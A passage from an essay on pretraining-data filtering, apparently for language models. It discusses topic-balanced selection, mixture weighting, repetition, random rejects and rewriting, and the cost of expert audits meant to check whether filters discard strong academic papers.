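Ranking papers only against others in their subfield removes the filter's preference between subfields. Wettig and colleagues decided how much text to take from each combination of topic and format, then kept the highest-scoring pages within each. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.2% with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and from 55.1% to 56.1% with DataComp-LM's. *Olmo 3* also ranks web pages within topics, and ByteDance balanced its arXiv papers by subject after scoring them.

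These results show that balance doesn't have to hurt a general model, but the chosen balance may still have been unfair to some fields. Wettig and colleagues picked the proportions they predicted would do best on two benchmarks, and warn that the predictions are noisy and may not carry over to larger models. Their 24 topics are also very broad, so a ranking within "Literature", which includes philosophy and linguistics, could still put every paper on medieval logic near the bottom.

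Choosing proportions by benchmark can eliminate a subfield. Diao and colleagues, also at Nvidia, grouped documents into 1,000 clusters by similarity and removed all but 240 based on average quality scores. A strong paper in a low-scoring cluster would be removed however high its own score. They merged the remaining clusters and trained small models on 112 mixtures to find the best proportions. In the mixture they chose, most clusters had weights close to zero. A billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 60.4% on reasoning benchmarks, compared with 57.9% for a random mixture.

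The researchers had deliberately favoured mixtures with few clusters, and they were continuing to train a model that had already processed 10 trillion tokens. When they built a mixture for training from scratch, they needed a more even balance. Someone assembling a field's best work should take the proportions from the field itself, for example from the number of strong papers that experts find in each subfield, and set a minimum for small subfields.

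### Weights, random rejects and new sources

Lower weights keep some low-scoring text without giving it equal influence. *Olmo 3* found that repeating the best documents worked better than a single cut-off when text was limited. In its example, which builds a 250-billion-token mix from a pool of a trillion tokens, a flat filter would take the top quarter once. The better method repeated the top 5% and filled the rest of the mix with single copies. But if the top 5% appears three times, it fills 150 billion tokens and leaves room for only the next 10% of the pool. The corpus then covers 15% of the pool instead of 25%, so this kind of weighting can lose more strong papers than a flat cut.

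A developer who wants breadth would have to give the top papers less weight or pay for a longer training run. The best filtering threshold tends to loosen as computation grows, so a longer run is easier to justify for large models. Strong papers that an audit recovers probably also need repetition, along with summaries and discussions in different words, or the model may learn almost nothing from them.

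*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* provides a precedent for keeping some low-scoring documents, since GPT-3's filter used a random threshold. Adding rejected papers completely at random is an inefficient correction. In the audit example, adding 450,000 of them raises recall by only about 3 percentage points, and choosing the same number from just below the threshold would probably recover more. Random rejects are more useful for measurement, because a developer who keeps a labelled random sample can test later filters on papers that the current one would have removed.

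Licensed and scanned collections add texts that no change to the filter can recover. Developers can also keep a larger share of a good source. The *Olmo 3* mix includes 83% of the academic PDFs that survived cleaning, but only 33% of the web pages. Its developers think that small, valuable sources have little effect in the main stage of pretraining and are better saved for a shorter later stage, where they make up a larger share of the text. A scanned run of one philosophy journal would be one such source. Nobody has published a comparison of how models trained with and without such a collection perform when tested on its arguments.

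Retraction labels address text that a filter wrongly accepted, but they don't recover good text that it wrongly rejected. Although labels in a prompt helped models choose the right version, nobody has shown that labels in training text work as well.

Developers can also rewrite low-scoring text instead of dropping it. When Su and colleagues had a model rewrite such text in the style of Wikipedia, the average benchmark score rose from 52.5 to 54.0, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced misinformation, and they did not check the rewrites against the originals. Rewriting is too risky for a paper whose value lies in a precise argument, unless the original stays in the corpus.

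### Fashion, quotas and the price of expert time

The most serious objection to the audit is that experts follow fashions too. If the whole profession has dismissed a school of thought that the filter also tends to remove, measured recall will be misleadingly high. Hiding names and journals doesn't help, because experts can recognize the approach from the text itself.

Auditors can reduce the problem by recruiting experts from rival schools, other countries and neighbouring disciplines, and by asking a sympathetic specialist to make the best case for each disputed paper. They should then report recall twice, first counting a paper as strong if a majority of the experts approve of it, and then if at least one expert defends it in detail. A large gap between the two figures would mean that the answer depends heavily on taste. Neither figure can include work that no living expert appreciates,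 so the audit measures agreement with a diverse group of careful readers. That is still much closer to measuring merit than similarity to Wikipedia is.

Critics are right that quotas admit weak work. If a subfield has 1,000 papers, 20 of them strong, a quota of 100 lets in at least 80 weaker ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the data is for. For a large model, gaining the 20 strong papers is probably worth including some dull ones, but confident false claims do more damage. A developer could base each subfield's quota on its audited share of strong work, instead of giving every subfield the same percentage, and have experts check the quota papers for serious errors.

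Expert time is expensive. If three specialists each spend two hours per paper on 800 papers, the audit takes 4,800 hours, which at $100 an hour comes to $480,000. Peng and colleagues paid $13,858 for GPT-4 to rate 35,700 documents, or about 39 cents each. But rating a whole corpus with models can take a lot of computation. Zhuang and colleagues estimate that running their 11 rating models took about 1.4 times as much computation as training their 1.3-billion-parameter model, though only 17% as much as training a larger one. A model that rates papers may also have the same biases as the filter, which are what the audit is supposed to detect.

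Reading in two stages would reduce the total to about 2,100 hours, with one expert spending 20 minutes on each of the 800 papers and three experts each fully reading the 300 most promising. Some papers whose merit appears only late in the text will fail the first stage, so the experts should also fully read a small random sample of the rejected papers.

Auditors could also reuse the ratings to test any number of filters on the same papers, much as a study described in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* ran ten classifiers over the same sample of web pages. Several developers could share the cost of the ratings. They would have to keep the rated papers out of their classifiers' training data, because a filter trained on those papers will recognise them even if it is no better at finding others.
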